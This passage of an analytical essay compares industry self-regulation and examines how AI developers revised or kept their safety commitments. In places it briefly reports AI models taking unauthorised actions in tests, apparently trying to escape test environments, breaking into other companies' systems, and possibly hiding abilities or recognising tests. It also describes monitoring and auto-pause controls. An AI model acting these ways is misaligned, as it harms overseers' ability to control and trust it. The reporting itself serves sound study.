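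Rees regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The operators also faced the threat of closure, which made their cooperation less voluntary than "self-regulation" suggests.

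The operators' shared interest in avoiding accidents also did not persuade them to buy every worthwhile safeguard. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactive material from gas that a damaged reactor has to release. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* reports that the American industry thought the filters too expensive and that neither US nor Japanese regulators required them. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released unfiltered gas, and the contamination forced about 100,000 people to move away for years. The NRC's staff estimated that a filter would cost $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

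Peer inspectors also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had been inspecting the plant for two decades, and the company had recently persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it postpone a shutdown for inspection.

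### The four industries compared

| | Banks before 2008 | Northern cod | Deepwater Horizon | US nuclear operators after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the loss? | Mostly homeowners, workers and taxpayers | The whole fishing region and taxpayers | Mostly BP, apart from the deaths and some of the harm to the coast | The plant's owner, other operators and, in a worse accident, the public |
| Was the danger visible beforehand? | Partly, but ratings and accounting hid much of it | To inshore fishers, but not to officials until 1989 | Yes, but the crew explained the signs away | Yes, once one reactor had partly melted |
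| Could rivals watch each other? | Hardly | Poorly outside the 200-mile limit | Hardly | Yes, through INPO |
| Did a warning come before the worst event? | Yes, and most people ignored it | Yes, and the government acted too slowly | Yes, but it did not reach the crew | Yes, and the industry acted on it |

Every industry in the table had a warning, so warnings alone do not explain the difference. BP stood to bear most of the loss from a disaster, but that did not prevent one either. The nuclear operators had a warning that frightened the whole industry without killing anyone, a way to see whether others were being careful, and a regulator that could close a plant. Four cases are too few to determine which of these mattered most. Official inquiries also follow disasters more often than years of safe operation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often self-interest fails. It does show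 that an industry can cause a disaster despite having every reason to avoid it.

AI developers meet some of the conditions that helped the nuclear operators. The Hugging Face break-in was an early warning that did little damage, and within three months METR's evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. Many executives also talk about the danger more openly than bankers did before 2008. But most of the loss from a large disaster would fall on other people, as it did in banking, and rivals cannot see one another's unreleased models. No regulator backs the evaluators with settled power like the NRC's to shut a plant, and no insurer requires their approval as a condition of cover. Other differences from nuclear power also make self-regulation harder for AI. American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another to run its plant well,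 whereas a developer that explains its methods may help a rival overtake it. Reactors stay much the same for decades, while a new AI model can make an inspector's experience out of date within months. Nuclear operators could also learn from a meltdown that killed nobody, but AI developers may not get such a chance, because their first serious failure could be irreversible.

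## What developers did with their own safety commitments

AI developers have been writing red lines for themselves since 2023, so their conduct is a more direct test of the argument from self-interest than the history of banks or oil companies. If self-interest were enough to stop developers from crossing these lines, they would keep the promises in their safety frameworks even when that became expensive.

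### What would count as evidence

In almost any of the games described earlier, a developer would keep a promise that required little sacrifice, so only promises that require a large sacrifice help identify which game it is in. If a developer has promised to pause under certain conditions, and pausing would now cost it billions of dollars in lost business, what it does next should depend on the game.

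| Game | If rivals do not match the pause | If rivals visibly match it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Assurance game | Drops the promise or makes it conditional | Keeps the promise |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Drops the promise | Drops the promise or looks for a way around it |

A developer that drops a promise because its rivals won't match it is therefore not in a harmony game, but it could be in either of the other two. To tell which, someone would have to observe its behavior while its rivals are visibly holding back.

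Developers may also change a promise because they have learned more about the danger. In that case, we would expect some changes to make the rules stricter, and we would not expect developers to loosen rules mainly when those rules are about to take effect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. Its central promise, quoted by PC Gamer, was that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

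Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From October 2024, it could loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding.

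Anthropic's promise therefore already depended on rivals' behavior 16 months before the company withdrew it. A developer whose own interest favored restraint whatever its rivals did would not need such an exception. Anthropic's change log and an analysis by Williams and Freund describe the company's other changes.

| Version | Added or made stricter | Dropped or made looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Automatic safeguards for models that can self-replicate; full tests every three months (now six) |
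| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a category for sabotage by AI; published safety goals | The promise to pause; the promise of security against theft by states |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the company's trustees to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |

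Anthropic made some rules stricter, as we would expect if it were honestly revising them in light of what it learned. But most of the additions concern what the company measures and reports, while several of the rules it loosened could have delayed a model.

The change to the self-replication rule is the one closest to a red line the campaign proposes. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said the original rule was a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and that the abilities it had in mind did not justify the stronger safeguards. That may be right, but the company could change the rule without anyone else's agreement.

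The timing of two other changes looks worse. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first activated its higher level of safeguards. Under that version, the company no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

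On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said this was getting harder to rule out. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included much of what the old rule would have required. It no longer had to do the same for later models, though its new risk reports include some of the same material.

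### The reasons for withdrawing it

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that a lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front. Anthropic's announcement gave several others.

One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had applied the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

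This is a good reason to stop expecting thresholds to alert the public, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a developer that isn't sure whether a model is dangerous can still hold it back.

Another reason was that Anthropic might be unable to keep the promise. According to a RAND report, security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

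Williams and Freund also report the argument that a developer has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards. They at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They still worry because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and calling the danger unacceptable in a risk report while carrying on would not get the same reaction.

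### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list includes safeguards that Anthropic considers necessary but is unwilling to promise alone. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, the company's own plan includes ambitious security projects, complete records of important development work, and checks on its models' behaviour. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

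Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have shown they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a competitor has introduced a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The word "all" makes the condition about competitors hard to meet, because a single careless company can release Anthropic from the promise. If five competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of making a strong case for their own safety, the chance that all five do so is only 33 percent. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead resembles the Subversion world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader can pause without losing too much.

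In April 2026, about five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic added a statement in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. This reassured readers who thought the company had ruled out pausing, but any company may pause without a policy that says so. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and keeps the appendix on competitors. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

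Anthropic has done well on its published goals, which it says are not hard commitments. By April it had launched its planned security projects. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system meant to find at least as many ways around its biological weapons safeguards as hundreds of outside testers had. The company had been only moderately confident of achieving this, so the goal wasn't trivial. Still, none of these goals required Anthropic to stop anything, and a company can improve its record by choosing easier goals, as orchestras do by choosing easier pieces in Downs and colleagues' example.

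### A threshold crossed in November

Anthropic's remaining research threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Version 3.1 of its policy clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The clarification probably makes the threshold harder to reach, since faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

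On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

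METR, an outside group, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that AI was responsible for much of the speedup.

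Anthropic's announcement fits the argument about incentives. In February, when crossing a research threshold would have brought new duties, the company concluded that it had not crossed it. It declared the threshold met in November, when crossing it was much less burdensome, even though no single model had clearly met it yet. Another explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares and could be sued if it misled investors.

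Under version 3.0's definitions, the appendix on competitors would have applied to this decision. Neither condition for a delay seems to have held. By Amodei's own account of how close the race is, Anthropic had no large lead. It would also have struggled to find strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk, since OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

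Anthropic postponed training its next model nine months after withdrawing its 2023 policy's promise of almost exactly this kind of delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its first framework as a draft in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of danger. The company would release only models that rated medium or lower with their safeguards in place, and would continue to develop only those that rated high or lower.

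In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote this framework, the Preparedness Framework, and added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so it must:

- confirm that the other developer has really done this;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
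- announce the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than the exception Anthropic had introduced six months earlier, and the duty to announce a change would make the clause hard to use quietly. The test of overall risk is less reassuring, because small increases can add up. Suppose a reckless newcomer's model creates a 10 percent risk of disaster, and four established developers would each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could truthfully say that its own change makes little difference, but together they would raise the risk to 12 percent.

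Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the 2025 version, Google presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The three leading American developers thus all have policies that make their rivals' conduct a factor.

OpenAI and Google have also moved in opposite directions on one of the campaign's proposed red lines. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in its framework and chose to handle it through rules for users. Five months later, Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies faced similar competition, so they probably disagreed about the danger or how to deal with it.

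Google's best-known retreat was from its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The company made the promise after employees protested against its work on a US military drone programme, and it removed that list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote at the time that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

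The weapons pledge was a red line in the full sense, since it named uses that Google would refuse at any price. Google dropped it after almost seven years, although its wording had not proved too vague to apply. Google may have changed its mind about whether helping democratic armies is wrong, but military demand for AI was growing at the time, and Google cited competition.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

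Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2026, more than a year after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had one, including Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund.

Signatories agreed to publish a framework and to say what they would do if they could not stay below their thresholds for intolerable risk. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

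The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52 percent just by adopting the best practices in existing frameworks. Each of those practices was feasible for at least one developer, so competition alone can't explain why the others lacked them. Some may have given the work little attention.

A company can also have a framework but be slow to report on it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

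### Restraint that no framework required

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month. It found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them. The danger was therefore not just advertising, although calling a model too dangerous to sell does attract attention.

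This restriction is the strongest example supporting the view that developers will observe a red line voluntarily. The campaign wants to forbid the uncontrolled release of AI able to attack critical infrastructure, and Anthropic held such a model back for two months while it prepared safeguards. Its safety framework did not require the delay. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the framework had removed its references to hacking two months earlier.

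Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms in February was also independent of the framework, and it led to far larger losses for the company. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it turned down the department, so its willingness to accept losses can't be inferred from its safety policy.

OpenAI's main pause in 2026 followed an accident, the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April.

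Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions, in tests with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs. Both companies slowed or paused some training and releases but kept developing more capable models.

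The simpler explanation for these pauses is that both developers had had similar accidents and needed to fix similar faults, not that they were responding to each other's restraint. An automatic pause is also a modest commitment device, because it takes the decision away from staff who might prefer to let a test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### The price of a six-week delay

Anthropic's November delay took up staff as well as time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. If AI is improving twice as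 fast as a year ago, six weeks now bring as much progress as 12 weeks did then. However, a company that postpones one training run can still improve its existing models.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher that day and closed up 15.9 percent. If shareholders reward restraint, developers have much more reason to hold back than in the worked examples, and the game might even be a harmony game. But one day's trading is poor evidence, and investors may have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

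Outside pressure could also explain the delay. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its interests, and sometimes doesn't. He thinks that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. If pressure caused the delay, the restraint depends on critics continuing to apply it.

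The waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model for research shows more clearly what the company will do alone. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, which is 16 to 23 percent of the period he proposed for everyone. A developer whose own interest favored the full period, whatever the others did, would have no reason to hold off until they adopted it too.

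### METR's review of the risk report

Risk reports were supposed to make up for some of the commitments Anthropic had withdrawn. They cover released models and unreleased ones that pose significant extra risks, and Anthropic must acknowledge in them when the overall danger is high. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create, its board and trustees must approve the report.

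In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

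Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The danger METR describes therefore grows with each more capable model unless safeguards also improve. If a developer has stayed within a red line only because its models were too weak to cross it, it has not yet shown that it will stop when a model is capable of crossing it.

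The review was itself limited, because METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the company began giving evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic was more open than its framework required in letting such harsh criticism appear, since version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

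### Pressure, honest revision or waiting for others

Pressure may explain why developers dropped some of their commitments, but it doesn't explain the restraint they showed in other cases. Google withdrew its weapons pledge as the military market grew, and Anthropic dropped a research threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out having crossed it. But Anthropic also chose not to sell Mythos Preview in April and rejected the Department of War's terms.

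Anthropic's defence is that it learned which of its thresholds were badly drawn and which promises it could not keep. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The biological tests were ambiguous, and several revisions added duties. But this defence doesn't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made exceptions for what their competitors might do, since learning that a threshold is vague is no reason to make a safeguard depend on a rival.

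The exceptions fit best with promises that depend on others acting too. So do Anthropic's separate lists of what it will do alone and what everyone should do, and its 14-day version of a 60-day rule. This evidence counts against harmony for the more demanding safeguards. Harmony remains plausible for less demanding ones, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, which Anthropic has promised to maintain whatever its rivals do.

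The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks are not independent evidence, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and staff move between companies. Suppose such a clause is twice as likely to appear if self-interest is not enough to restrain developers. Three independent clauses would then turn even odds that self-interest is not enough into odds of 8 to 1. If OpenAI and Google largely followed Anthropic's example, the odds are closer to 2 to 1. Anthropic also dominates the record because it publishes so much. Counting broken promises would unfairly favour the most secretive companies, because a developer that never made a clear promise cannot be caught breaking one.

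Nothing so far shows whether developers would keep their conditional promises, because their conditions have hardly ever been met. Anthropic's delay is a chance to find out. If OpenAI and Google visibly slow down too and Anthropic then extends its delay, that would be evidence of an assurance game. If they slow down and Anthropic uses the time to pull ahead, it would look more like a prisoner's dilemma. If they don't slow down and Anthropic resumes in January, the two games will remain hard to tell apart. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of its research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
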